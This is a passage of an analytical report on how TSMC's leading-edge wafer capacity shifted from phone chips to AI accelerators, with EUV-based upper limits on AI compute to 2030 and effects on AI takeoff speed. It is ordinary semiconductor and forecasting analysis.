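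If orders for N3 phone chips had fallen in line with the whole phone market, from growth of about 2% to a decline of 14%, phone makers would have given up about 70,000 of their 437,000 wafers, or under 4% of N3 output. The true number is probably lower, because the decline is mainly in cheap phones. IDC expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, although part of that drop comes from phones whose prices will have risen above $200. TSMC's Wei said in April that the phone and PC markets were a little softer but expensive phones were doing better. In October, TSMC was still planning cautiously for consumer products in 2027, even though phone revenue had just risen 10% in a quarter.

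Weak sales of cheap phones could still give AI companies more N3 wafers, even though those phones never used N3, because TSMC can convert idle N5 lines to N3.

Memory also makes this cause hard to separate from competition with AI. SemiAnalysis says that HBM takes most of the new memory capacity, which leaves less for phones and PCs. So when a phone maker cancels processor orders because memory costs too much, AI demand may be the underlying reason. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because a phone maker that has lost its buyers won't compete with AI for processor wafers, as it would if it were only short of wafers.

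### How TSMC decides who gets wafers

TSMC doesn't sell its wafers to the highest bidder. Wei told analysts on TSMC's July call that the company wouldn't suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers couldn't survive that. Prices have risen gradually. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 62.3% in the fourth quarter of 2025 (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) to 67.7% two quarters later. That is still below the 86% Wei cited for a memory company.

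Early commitments matter a lot. Nvidia made its non-cancellable orders well before Google or Amazon did and, according to Patel, may have paid deposits too. Some of Google's and Amazon's chips were also up to a couple of quarters late, so Nvidia's main rivals could not yet use their wafers when Nvidia was asking for more.

TSMC also checks whether customers can use what they order. Wei said in July that every customer gives an honest forecast but that "all the truth together is not a truth", since each one plans to win a large share of the same market. TSMC looks at the progress of data-centre buildings and racks to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. By October, it was sending its own staff to check construction and power at American sites. Patel says TSMC also asked makers of circuit boards and memory whether they could support Nvidia's plans. A company that wants many more wafers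 at short notice has to show that the rest of its supply chain is ready.

TSMC also has a profit motive to favour AI companies. Patel says that TSMC earns higher margins on AI chips than on phone chips because its lead over other foundries is greater in AI chips. SemiAnalysis adds that AI chips are larger and need more complex packaging, so each one brings in more money. AI chips have also driven most of TSMC's recent growth, while the phone market has been nearly saturated.

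But TSMC also values steady customers, even when they grow more slowly. Amazon, for example, uses N3 for both Graviton, an ordinary server processor, and Trainium, an AI accelerator. Patel says TSMC is keener to give Amazon wafers for Graviton than for Trainium because it expects demand for processors to be more stable, and that the same is true of AMD's processors and GPUs.

This preference makes sense for a company that has to pay for factories whether or not anyone uses them. Culpium calculates that depreciation, the yearly cost of past spending on factories and tools, made up 45% of TSMC's cost of revenue in 2024 but 5.7% of Nvidia's. If AI demand collapsed, Nvidia could write off its unsold chips, while TSMC would be left with expensive idle factories. Apple's orders offer some protection because they cover many kinds of chip made in at least a dozen TSMC factories.

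These motives conflict, and outsiders disagree about the result. SemiAnalysis says AI customers got clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. In April, however, Wei said "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". TSMC has an obvious reason to tell customers this, while SemiAnalysis is inferring TSMC's choices from its own model of wafer orders. AI companies could also gain capacity without explicit favouritism, by ordering earlier and making firmer commitments.

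Some of the extra wafers for AI data centres become CPUs rather than accelerators. TSMC's Wei said in July that the company was working with customers to balance their wafers among CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. AI agents had increased demand for CPUs, which are made on the same leading-edge nodes.

### Google's two requests

Google's experience shows how much the timing of an order matters. The details are uncertain because Patel reconstructs the events from data on wafer orders and data centres and calls the account his own narrative.

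Early in the third quarter of 2025, Google's planned TPU capacity rose several times within six weeks. Much of the increase was for Anthropic, which had seen its need for computing power before Google saw its own. The change was so sudden that Google had to explain to TSMC why it wanted the wafers.

Demand for Google's own AI products then jumped, and Google went back to TSMC towards the end of the year. This time TSMC was sold out and reportedly offered only 5% to 10% more for 2026. Google had to fill some of its data centres with Nvidia GPUs, although its own TPUs suited its needs better.

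The two requests came only a few months apart. In the summer of 2025, a large customer could still substantially raise its allocation for the following year, but by winter it could get only a small addition. Consistent with this timing, Epoch AI's data show that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled in the third quarter of 2026, about a year after Google's first request.

An extra wafer takes five to seven months to become an accelerator. That is the physical minimum for shifting capacity, and a year is closer to what a large customer has managed. The extra time presumably comes from contracts and from the need to book packaging and memory.

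### How fast the shift was, and whether it could reverse

AI's share of N3 capacity rose between seven- and twelvefold from 2025 to 2026, much faster than any other change in the record. Its share of N3 and N5 combined rose only two- to threefold, because AI already used many N5 wafers.

The shift took a single year, but the preparations took much longer. AI companies started designing their N3 accelerators one to two years earlier, and Apple's move to N2 had been on TSMC's schedule for even longer. Several accelerator families then moved to N3 at once, just as Apple began to leave. A shift this fast is unlikely on a node where AI companies have no designs ready or where phone makers have no newer node to move to.

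TSMC's caution also contributed to the shift. Stratechery points out that TSMC's capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT, and rose strongly only in 2025. TSMC had few new factories ready when AI demand reached N3. Wei said in January 2026 that the company would rely mainly on higher productivity to increase output in 2026 and 2027. If TSMC had built more factories, AI companies could have had the same number of wafers with a smaller share of the total.

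The shift hasn't yet reversed, because AI demand didn't fall during these years. If it did fall, the same N3 machines could go back to making phone chips, but several things would slow the return. AI companies have signed orders they can't cancel. They are also prepaying for new capacity, according to Patel, who thinks TSMC may eventually ask Apple to book and pay two years ahead as well. Where TSMC has converted N5 lines to N3, makers of cheaper phones would have fewer of the N5 lines their chips were designed for.

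The best argument that the shift is temporary comes from Kundojjala and colleagues, who expect Apple's share to recover from 48% on N2 and A16 to 67% on A14. But Patel, a co-author of that January analysis, said in March that Apple would no longer take most of the volume on new nodes. By October, Wei was reporting that more customers were working on A14 than had been working on N2 at the same stage. That makes a 67% share look less likely, although companies can work on a node without ordering many wafers.

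### What a larger or forced shift would add

From 2023 to 2026, TSMC kept supplying phone makers while AI companies asked for more wafers than it could make. In July, an analyst suggested that demand at 3 nm and below was 30% to 50% above supply. TSMC's Wei wouldn't confirm a number but called the gap very big, and in October he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

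If the analyst's range applied to N3 alone, unmet demand would be 0.6 to 0.95 million wafers a year. That is more than the 437,000 that phones used, so AI companies could probably have used every phone wafer if they had the packaging and memory to match. TSMC left those wafers with phone customers, so the speed of the shift up to 2026 reflects its policy and its customers' contracts as well as physical limits. A government order or a much higher price could produce a faster shift.

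A rough calculation shows how differently the two groups would respond to price. The N3 wafers that phones used in 2026 cost about $8.7 billion at $20,000 each. They would make about 8 GW of Rubin chips. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre at about $50 billion, so 8 GW would cost about $400 billion. If TSMC charged five times as much for the wafers, that total would rise by only 9%.

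If a wafer yields 580 working processors, it costs a phone maker about $34 per phone. Doubling the wafer price would add another $34, which the maker of an expensive phone could probably absorb or pass on. A fivefold increase would add about $140, which many buyers would notice. So Apple could probably match a moderate price rise in an auction, but AI companies could keep bidding long after phone makers had to stop.

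The closest example is memory, where suppliers did let prices rise steeply. IDC forecast that phone sales would fall by about 14% in 2026, although phone makers had earlier expected growth. But most of the lost sales were of cheap phones. To free many N3 wafers, prices would have to deter buyers of expensive phones, and the memory shortage had not deterred them by the third quarter of 2026.

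## Forecasts and upper limits for total AI compute

Forecasters in 2024 and 2025 expected AI chips to use a fairly small share of leading-edge capacity until at least 2027. By 2026, AI's share had probably exceeded most of those forecasts. More recent estimates start from EUV machines, because every leading-edge chip needs them and only ASML makes them. On Patel's figures, the machines installed by the end of 2030 could support about 200 GW of new AI compute a year if they were used only for AI chips, or 100 GW if AI chips took half their time. At its recent growth rate, AI chip production would reach the 200 GW limit around 2030.

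### Forecasts that gave AI a small share

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether the computing power used to train the largest AI models could keep growing about 4× a year until 2030. It estimated that factories were making 100,000 to 330,000 leading-edge wafers a month and that output would grow 5–20% a year, for a total of 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030. It expected about 20% of them to go to data-centre GPUs. Epoch thought packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit GPU production more than wafers would, so it based its forecast of 30–100% annual growth in GPU production on those industries' plans.

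In Epoch's median case, one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run in 2030. Epoch assumed that this developer would own 10–40% of the world's AI chips and use about 80% of its chips for training. If it owned a quarter of the world's AI chips and used 80% of them for the run, the world would have about 500 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch also calculated an upper bound, in which TSMC devoted all its capacity at 5 nm and below to GPUs from 2024 until 2030. This raised the largest possible training run about tenfold, but the gain from wafers alone was closer to fivefold, since the GPU share of wafers rose from 20% to 100%. The low end of Epoch's range rose tenfold, from 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while the high end rose only fourfold, from 5 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹. The low end probably represents cases where packaging and memory hold GPU production well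 below 20% of the wafers, so removing those limits helps more.

Dean reached a similar view in April 2025. AI accelerators had used at most 3% of TSMC's N5 and N3 capacity in 2023. Dean calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027, without counting any new factories. Four doublings of 3% give 48%, so the 40% figure implies a starting share of about 2.5%, which is consistent with "at most 3%". If capacity also grows 15% a year, as Dean assumed, the 48% falls to 27%.

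The doubling was only a stress test. Dean forecast that the total area of AI chips would grow from the equivalent of 3 million H100s in 2023 to 25 million in 2027, which implies a much smaller share.

| Growth in AI chip production, 2023–2027 | AI share in 2027, no new capacity | AI share in 2027, capacity growing 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year (16×) | 48% | 27% |
| Dean's own forecast (8.3×) | 25% | 14% |

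After 2027, Dean expected wafer limits to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65× a year to around 1.25×. With capacity growing 1.15× a year, AI's share would grow only 1.09× a year, and going from 40% to 90% would take nearly ten years. So the forecast includes only very slow reallocation after 2027.

### How the assumptions held up

AI's share of wafers rose faster than Dean expected. With capacity growing 15% a year, Dean's forecast implies a share of about 7% in 2025 and 11% in 2026. Epoch AI counted 10–12% for 2025, and estimates for 2026 range from about 15% (for accelerators alone) to 37%. SemiAnalysis' forecast implies about 50% for 2027, more than the stress test allowed.

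Dean was much closer on the amount of compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Across all the scenario's quantitative predictions, they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. They were grading a forecast published by their own organisation, the AI Futures Project, but Epoch's sales data are consistent with their finding on compute. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents to exist by the end of 2025, and Epoch counted more than 15 million sold.

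AI companies seem to have used far more wafers than expected for that compute. With 60 large dies per wafer, a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 95%, a wafer makes about 40 chips the size of an H100. Making the 9 million such chips that Dean forecast for 2025 would have taken about 225,000 wafers, but Epoch counted about 400,000. Yields may have been lower, or the chips may have delivered less computing power for their size than Dean assumed. Either way, a forecast could be about right on total compute but wrong about how many wafers were left to divert.

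The wafer shortage also came earlier than forecast. Dean thought wafer production was very unlikely to limit AI chip supply over the next three years, but less than a year later SemiAnalysis described N3 wafers as the main constraint. Dean had compared AI demand with combined N5 and N3 capacity, which hid the problem that most accelerator families would move to N3 at once.

Epoch's 2024 projection was too conservative about wafer supply. Epoch later counted 2.5 million leading-edge wafers for 2024 and 3.8 million for 2025. If TSMC's N3 and N5 lines were full in 2026, the world made about 4.7 million more. That would bring the three-year total to 11 million, already above the low end of Epoch's range for the whole period to 2030. If output then stayed at the 2026 level, the total for the period would reach about 30 million.

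The assumption that GPUs would get 20% of the wafers may also be too low. AI's share averaged about 9% over 2024 and 2025. If it stays between 25% and 35% from 2026 onwards, the average for 2024 to 2030 will be 22–30%. If accelerators actually have only 15% and stay there, the average will be about 14%. Epoch AI considered it plausible that Nvidia would outbid Apple and Qualcomm, noting that Apple had taken about 90% of N3 in 2023, but left this possibility out of its main projection.

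The large gain in Epoch's upper bound is no longer possible because it assumed AI companies would get every wafer from 2024 onwards, and other customers have since used most of three years' output. Raising AI's share of wafers from 25–35% in 2026 to 100% would multiply yearly AI chip output by about three or four.

### The limit set by EUV machines

Today's wafer capacity is a poor guide to 2030, because chipmakers will have built new factories by then. Patel expects the EUV tools those factories need to become the main bottleneck by 2028 or 2029, because ASML can't expand its output of them as fast as chipmakers can build data centres, packaging lines and even factories.

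The calculation counts EUV passes. In one pass, a tool exposes a whole wafer to the pattern for one layer:

**AI compute per year = tools × passes per tool per year × AI's share ÷ passes per gigawatt**

A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, and each wafer needs about 20 EUV passes, or 1.1 million passes for all of them. The N5 and memory wafers for the same gigawatt bring the total to about 2 million. Even at 20 passes each, the 6,000 N5 wafers account for only 0.12 million, so the 170,000 memory wafers must take about 0.8 million, or roughly five each. Memory therefore takes about 40% of the EUV time that AI chips need, so shifting EUV capacity to AI means diverting production at the memory makers as well as at TSMC.

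Patel estimates that a tool exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time:

**75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year**

Two million passes therefore need about 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds to 3.5. The tools cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the gigawatt of data centre they make possible. AI companies could easily afford more tools, but ASML can't make them quickly enough.

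Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV tools, according to Patel. ASML can make about 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, which would bring the total to about 700. At 3.5 tools per GW of annual output, that is enough for 200 GW a year if all the tools are used for AI chips. The limit is 100 GW a year if half are used for AI chips, and 50 GW if a quarter are.

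These rates apply to the end of 2030, since many of that year's new tools would still be in transit or being installed for much of the year. The roughly 600 tools in place at the start of 2030 would allow about 170 GW.

Sam Altman's target of 52 GW a year is for OpenAI alone. Patel considers it reasonable because it would take only about 25% of the total, but also expects OpenAI to have access to about 25% of the Blackwell GPUs that companies deploy in 2026. If OpenAI still had a quarter of new AI chips in 2030, 52 GW for OpenAI would mean 208 GW for the whole industry, leaving nothing for phones and PCs. Later in the interview, after adding the ambitions of Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk, Patel likewise says that the supply chain can't meet all of their demands.

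### What would raise or lower the limit

Patel deliberately ignores improvements in EUV machines. Newer machines expose more wafers per hour, and ASML is working to raise the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. But the fleet in 2030 will include machines from around 2020, which chipmakers can upgrade only partly. If every machine ASML delivers from 2026 onwards is 50% faster than Patel assumes, the whole fleet's output is about 30% higher.

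ASML may also deliver more tools. After ASML's second-quarter results, the investment newsletter *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence* (Capital Regime Intelligence) reported that the company planned to raise its capacity for standard EUV tools by about 30% in 2027, whereas deliveries rise only 14% in Patel's figures. In October, ASML again promised to expand, but it expected demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). Customers were already trying to secure orders for 2030.

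If deliveries grew 30% every year, ASML would ship about 200 tools in 2030, twice as many as Patel expects. The total number of tools would be only about 30% higher, because most of the extra ones would arrive late in the decade.

Even that would be hard. An EUV tool has four main parts: the light source, the optics and two moving stages, one for the wafer and one for the mask. The optics include about 18 curved mirrors, each with many near-perfect layers, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Carl Zeiss work on them. ASML's wider supply chain has more than ten thousand suppliers. Many of them have lived through booms and busts, and they plan for less demand than AI companies predict.

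The total number of passes also depends on how many wafers a gigawatt needs. Estimates based on Epoch's sales and wafer counts range from 26,000 to 38,000 wafers per gigawatt for older chips, excluding host processors and switches. If a gigawatt needed 38,000 N3 wafers and the same amount of memory, the total would fall to about 1.7 million passes.

| Change to Patel's figures | Limit if AI gets 100% | 50% | 25% |
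|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 GW a year | 100 | 50 |
| New tools are 50% faster | 260 | 130 | 65 |
| ASML's deliveries grow 30% a year | 260 | 130 | 65 |
| 38,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt | 240 | 120 | 60 |
| All three | 420 | 210 | 105 |

*Rates for the end of 2030.*

Other factors would lower the limit. Each new generation of HBM takes more memory wafers per bit. Future processor nodes may need more EUV passes, and a faulty batch of wafers uses as much EUV time as a good one. The tools also need cleanroom space, and SemiAnalysis expects a shortage of it to hold back supply until about 2028.

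More efficient chips would provide more compute within the same gigawatt limit. Epoch AI found that AI chips' operations per watt grew about 1.28× a year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, a gigawatt would provide about 2.7 times as much computing power after four years. Useful output can grow faster than arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6×.

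AI companies could also use chips made without EUV. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested reviving 7 nm lines, which could perhaps add another 50 or 100 GW. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, has about a third of the 16-bit computing speed of its recent successors. A new 7 nm design could close the part of that gap that comes from chip design.

Patel replied that companies might do this if compute became valuable enough, but that the real gap is much larger than a factor of three. Large models run on many chips, and DeepSeek, for example, served one of its models from groups of 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between nearby chips and about a tenth of that between racks. Smaller, older chips must send more of their data over the slower links. Older lines could therefore ease the EUV limit, but they would provide much less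 useful compute per gigawatt.

China is the other possible source. Patel expects it to have working EUV tools of its own by 2030, but not to be making many.

### Cumulative totals to 2030 and 2031

Forecasts of installed AI compute add up several years of production, so they can exceed 200 GW without contradicting Patel's limit. For example, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, uses Patel's figure of 700 tools to estimate that the world could make 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 to 2031. If AI gets 50% of EUV capacity, the total is 390 to 430 GW.

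These are six-year totals, and Patel's figures give nearly the same results. The table starts with 275 tools, adds Patel's yearly deliveries, and counts only tools in place at the start of each year.

| Year | EUV tools at start of year | Limit for that year, 100% share | Limit for that year, 50% share | Total since 2026, 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 275 | 79 GW | 39 GW | 39 GW |
| 2027 | 345 | 99 GW | 49 GW | 89 GW |
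| 2028 | 425 | 121 GW | 61 GW | 149 GW |
| 2029 | 512 | 146 GW | 73 GW | 222 GW |
| 2030 | 605 | 173 GW | 86 GW | 309 GW |
| 2031 | 705 | 201 GW | 101 GW | 410 GW |

*Deliveries for 2028 and 2029 are interpolated.*

Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 GW of installed AI compute by 2031, which it describes as within its conservative upper bound. The world already had about 30 GW at the start of 2026, so factories would need to make about 340 GW of new compute, or around 42% of the total EUV limit for the six years.

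In the same forecast, growth in installed compute slows from about 2.2× a year to 1.25× by 2031. Dean also gives a figure of 1.25×, but for growth in chips made per year. In Europe 2031's forecast, growth of 1.25× in the final year means adding about 75 GW, or 37% of that year's EUV limit.

In 2025, the AI Futures Project made a higher forecast of 435 GW of AI compute by 2030, according to Europe 2031. This is hard to reconcile with Dean's slowdown. Dean put installed compute at 62 GW in 2027, including 33 GW added that year. If chip production then grows 1.25× a year and chips' power draw relative to their size keeps rising at the same rate as before, the total reaches only about 260 GW by the end of 2030. Reaching 435 GW would therefore require faster growth in chip production, chips that draw more power for their size, or both.

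The AI Futures Project appears to have lowered its forecast since then. Europe 2031 describes its assumption of slower growth as in line with the Project's forthcoming work, but gives no new figure from that work. In July, the Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the Project thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, so its main storyline isn't a forecast of how compute would grow without such a policy.

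| Forecast | Installed AI compute | New compute needed from 2026 | Average share of EUV capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | 435 GW by 2030 | 405 GW | 66% |
| Europe 2031 | about 370 GW by 2031 | about 340 GW | 42% |

*Calculated from the yearly limits above, for the end of each year and with no chips retired.*

The AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast would need an average of two-thirds of the world's EUV capacity over five years, including the early years when AI's share was much lower. Europe 2031's forecast is easier to believe, since it needs less than half.

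Comparing gigawatts also makes the older forecasts look less accurate than they were. Dean expected AI data centres to need 15 GW at the end of 2025, half of Epoch's estimate, although the two roughly agree on the number of H100-equivalents. Dean allowed 0.75 kW for each H100-equivalent, while Epoch's totals imply about 2 kW. Converting Dean's compute forecast to gigawatts using today's power per H100-equivalent therefore gives a much larger number than Dean's own.

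The lowest recent forecast comes from Enverus, an energy-data company, which expects yearly AI chip production to reach 25 GW in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW (Haubert 2026, *The Binding Constraint*). Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% of all EUV passes in 2025 and expects that share to reach about 30% by 2030. It thinks that chipmakers have already committed their existing capacity to various markets and that AI will therefore grow mainly through new tools.

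Enverus's figure of 25 GW may count only the power that the chips themselves draw, which is about half of what their data centres draw. As a figure for whole data centres, it would seem far too low, since Patel expected the United States alone to add about 20 GW in 2026. Enverus's figure for 2023 is 1.2 GW, about half of the 2.6 GW that Dean's estimates for whole data centres come to for that year. Doubling 25 GW gives 50 GW, which is very close to 30% of the EUV limit for 2030.

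Enverus and Patel may therefore agree about what an EUV tool can produce and differ mainly about AI's share. Enverus gets some support from 2026, when many of the N3 wafers that AI companies gained came from growth in TSMC's output. But AI's share of N3 and N5 wafers also rose two- to threefold that year. If AI's share of EUV passes rose by only five to ten percentage points over five years, that would be a sharp slowdown.

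### How long the current growth rate could last

AI chip production has recently grown about 2.5× a year, more slowly than in 2023, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports growth of 3.3× a year, but that figure is for total installed capacity since 2022.

To compare the 2.5× trend with the EUV limit, we convert gigawatts into H100-equivalents. The table below starts from production of about 24 million H100-equivalents in 2026. A gigawatt of Rubin chips provides about 2 million, and we assume this rises 1.28× a year. The lower shares assume that the average new chip was already as efficient as Rubin in 2026, and the higher shares assume that this happens in 2027. The higher shares are more realistic, because Nvidia sold few Rubins in 2026.

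| Year | Production growing 2.5× a year | EUV limit | Share of EUV capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60 million H100-equivalents | 99 GW | 24–30% |
| 2028 | 150 million | 121 GW | 38–48% |
| 2029 | 375 million | 146 GW | 61–78% |
| 2030 | 940 million | 173 GW | 101–129% |

On these assumptions, the trend could continue through 2029 only if AI took most of the world's EUV capacity, and it would end in 2030 even if AI took all of it. If AI's share stopped at 50%, growth would slow in 2029. Together, the three improvements considered above would double the limit and postpone the slowdown by about a year and a half.

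Extrapolating the trend therefore implies a large shift of capacity to AI, whether or not the forecaster mentions it. In July 2026, the New York Times used Epoch's data to project that the number of AI chips would grow from about 20 million to about 200 million by the end of 2028 (quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*). If these are H100-equivalents, as the size of the numbers suggests, the projection is close to the trend in the table, and AI would need nearly half of the world's EUV capacity in 2028 to meet the projection.

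Processor wafers could run short before EUV tools do. At 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, staying on the trend would take about 1.7 million wafers in 2027, or 76% of what TSMC's N3 lines could make at their late-2026 rate. It would take about 3.2 million in 2028, so AI companies would need every wafer from those lines and about a million more from N2 or new N3 factories.

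## What the spare capacity means for the speed of AI takeoff

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does much of the work of improving AI. Diverted wafers could speed up a takeoff by supplying more chips for research. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, using all of the 2025 headroom (7.5×) would make AI research about 2.7 times as fast. Using the 2026 headroom (2.6× to 3.6×) would make it 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast, and using only the 1.5× left on N3 would make it 1.2 times as fast. These gains would take years to arrive in full. AI companies could get similar gains sooner by improving their software or moving chips they already have to research.

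### From wafers to faster research

More chips let a company run more experiments, train larger models and run more copies of any AI system that can do research. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains the effect of running more copies in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. If an AI worker can replace a human one, twice as many computers can run twice as many workers. The gain is larger than that because the company can also use some of the compute to train a better worker.

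Dean forecasts how the leading AI company would divide its compute at the end of 2027, in a scenario where AI has largely automated research. Experiments would take 35%, while generating training data, training models and serving customers would take about 20% each. Running the AI researchers would take only about 6%, enough for a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed. Dean warns that these figures depend heavily on the scenario, but they suggest that a company in a takeoff would run short of compute for experiments before it ran short of AI researchers.

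### Weeks, months and years

Better software takes effect fastest because a company can install it on every chip it already has. Shulman points out that a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) says that training a new frontier model takes about three months, and that improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning, take much less time.

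| Response | Time until the first gains | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | Weeks, or about three months for a new model | Every chip already installed |
| Diverted wafers | 5–7 months at the quickest, about a year in practice | The number of chips made from then on |
| New factories | 29–43 months | The number of chips made from then on |

The first gains from new chips are small, because a company adds them to a large existing stock. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist, based on how fast Nvidia's AI chip revenue has doubled. If AI companies used a headroom of 2.6×, that time would fall to under five months, counting from when the first chips from the diverted wafers are finished.

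### How takeoff models treat chip supply

The most detailed model is in Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. The model tracks the "effective compute" in the largest training run:

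**effective compute = software efficiency × compute per dollar × dollars spent on compute**

Davidson's best guess is that training the more capable AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the less capable one. The model's median takeoff lasts about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5 years.

Chip supply enters through the last term. Davidson expects companies and governments to buy all the chips factories can make once they recognise what advanced AI is worth, so growth in spending represents growth in the number of chips. The full *Takeoff speeds report* puts this growth at about 22% a year, or 1.25× when compounded. Davidson calls it a guess, based on TSMC's revenue growth, the time needed to build a factory and the growth of munitions output in the Second World War.

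Countries at war raised munitions output partly by refitting existing plants, which Davidson says won't be possible for cutting-edge chips. A car plant can't be refitted to make them, but TSMC can switch a line from phone chips to AI accelerators on the same node.

Davidson recognises that AI chips can displace others. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that the AI chip market was growing about 30% a year, and gives this figure little weight because the growth probably came from displacing other chips. It also lists the difficulty of switching production to AI chips as a big uncertainty. But the model has no separate step in which AI companies take over wafer capacity from phones.

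In Davidson's model, the closest equivalent to this spare capacity is the fraction of the world's compute used for the largest training run. Davidson thought this fraction could still grow 10- to 100-fold after 2030. In an extreme case, one company would buy most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and make its largest training run 100 times bigger. But the model's central estimate of the world's compute counts only separate graphics chips. Adding the processors in phones and other devices would make the total about ten times larger.

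The model therefore probably underestimates the growth of AI chip production while AI's share of wafers is rising. The number of AI wafers more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Once the share stops rising, growth of 1.25× a year looks more reasonable, which is also the rate Dean expects for chip production after 2027.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson and colleagues, describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or builds more chip factories with the help of robots. The paper doesn't discuss taking over phone or PC lines, though it does mention that better manufacturing processes could let existing factories make more chips. Diverted wafers don't fit neatly into any of the loops, because they increase the number of AI chips as new factories do, but within months.

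They would also add little compared with what the loops could add in the long run. Davidson and colleagues estimate that new factories could multiply compute by about 100,000 before reaching the limits of Earth's available energy. They also estimate that a jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, a 7.5× increase is 29% of such a jump, a 2.6× increase is 14% and a 1.5× increase is 6%.

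Shulman is the only one of the three who treats diverting chip production as an important source of growth. In 2023, Shulman saw room for AI compute to grow more than tenfold if existing factories switched to AI chips and companies used the chips in their clouds for large training runs. Nvidia had accounted for less than 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2021, and most of its chips were not for AI. Dean's estimate for 2023 supports this, because if AI had at most 3% of N5 and N3 wafers and could reach 90%, its share could grow at least 30×.

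Shulman thought this growth, together with better chips, could support training runs costing up to $100 billion, but that trillion-dollar runs would need new factories. He called the rapid redirection of resources into AI "a one-time thing". If it ended without producing AI that could do research, he thought progress would slow to the pace of economic and population growth. He does mention wartime conversion of factories, but for making robots. He said a converted car industry could make perhaps a billion human-sized robots a year.

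Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat software in more detail than Davidson's 2023 model does. But they leave out hardware research and growth in compute spending, so the 2023 model is still the better starting point for a forecast that includes wafer supply.

### What the headroom would do to research speed

Suppose that research speed grows with the square root of compute:

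**research speed-up = √(compute with diversion ÷ compute without it)**

Research runs on the installed stock of chips, so it speeds up later than chip production does. The table is based on the same assumptions as the worked example at the start: output would grow 1.55× a year at a constant AI share, and the diversion takes three years.

| Headroom | Stock after three years, compared with no diversion | Research speed-up then | Research speed-up once the stock has caught up |
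|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5× (N3 and N5, 2025) | 4.1× | 2.0× | 2.7× |
| 3.6× (N3 and N5, 2026, TrendForce's share) | 2.3× | 1.5× | 1.9× |
| 2.6× (N3 and N5, 2026, SemiAnalysis' share) | 1.8× | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| 1.5× (N3 only, 2026) | 1.3× | 1.1× | 1.2× |

Ordinary compute growth of 1.55× a year would take 4.6 years to match the 7.5× gain, 2.2 years to match the 2.6× gain and 11 months to match the 1.5× gain. This comparison doesn't depend on the square root.

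If humans still do most of the research, the speed-up also fades, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Economists describe this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Davidson and Houlden estimate *r* at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If *r* is 1.2, keeping research effort 2.7 times higher eventually makes software about 3.3 times more efficient than it would otherwise have been, and then progress returns to its old pace. Keeping effort 1.2 times higher makes software about 1.3 times more efficient.

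Once AI does the research, better software also means more and better researchers. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last, at least for a while. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r*, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, but cautions that the data are limited. The same number of extra chips could therefore matter much more during a takeoff than before one, unless a shortage of compute stops the process.

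### Does research speed grow with the square root of compute?

A convenient middle assumption is that research grows with the square root of compute. If a lab divides its research budget sensibly between compute and people, the effect of slightly more compute depends on compute's share of the budget. With an even split, 1% more compute gives about 0.5% more research, as the square root implies.

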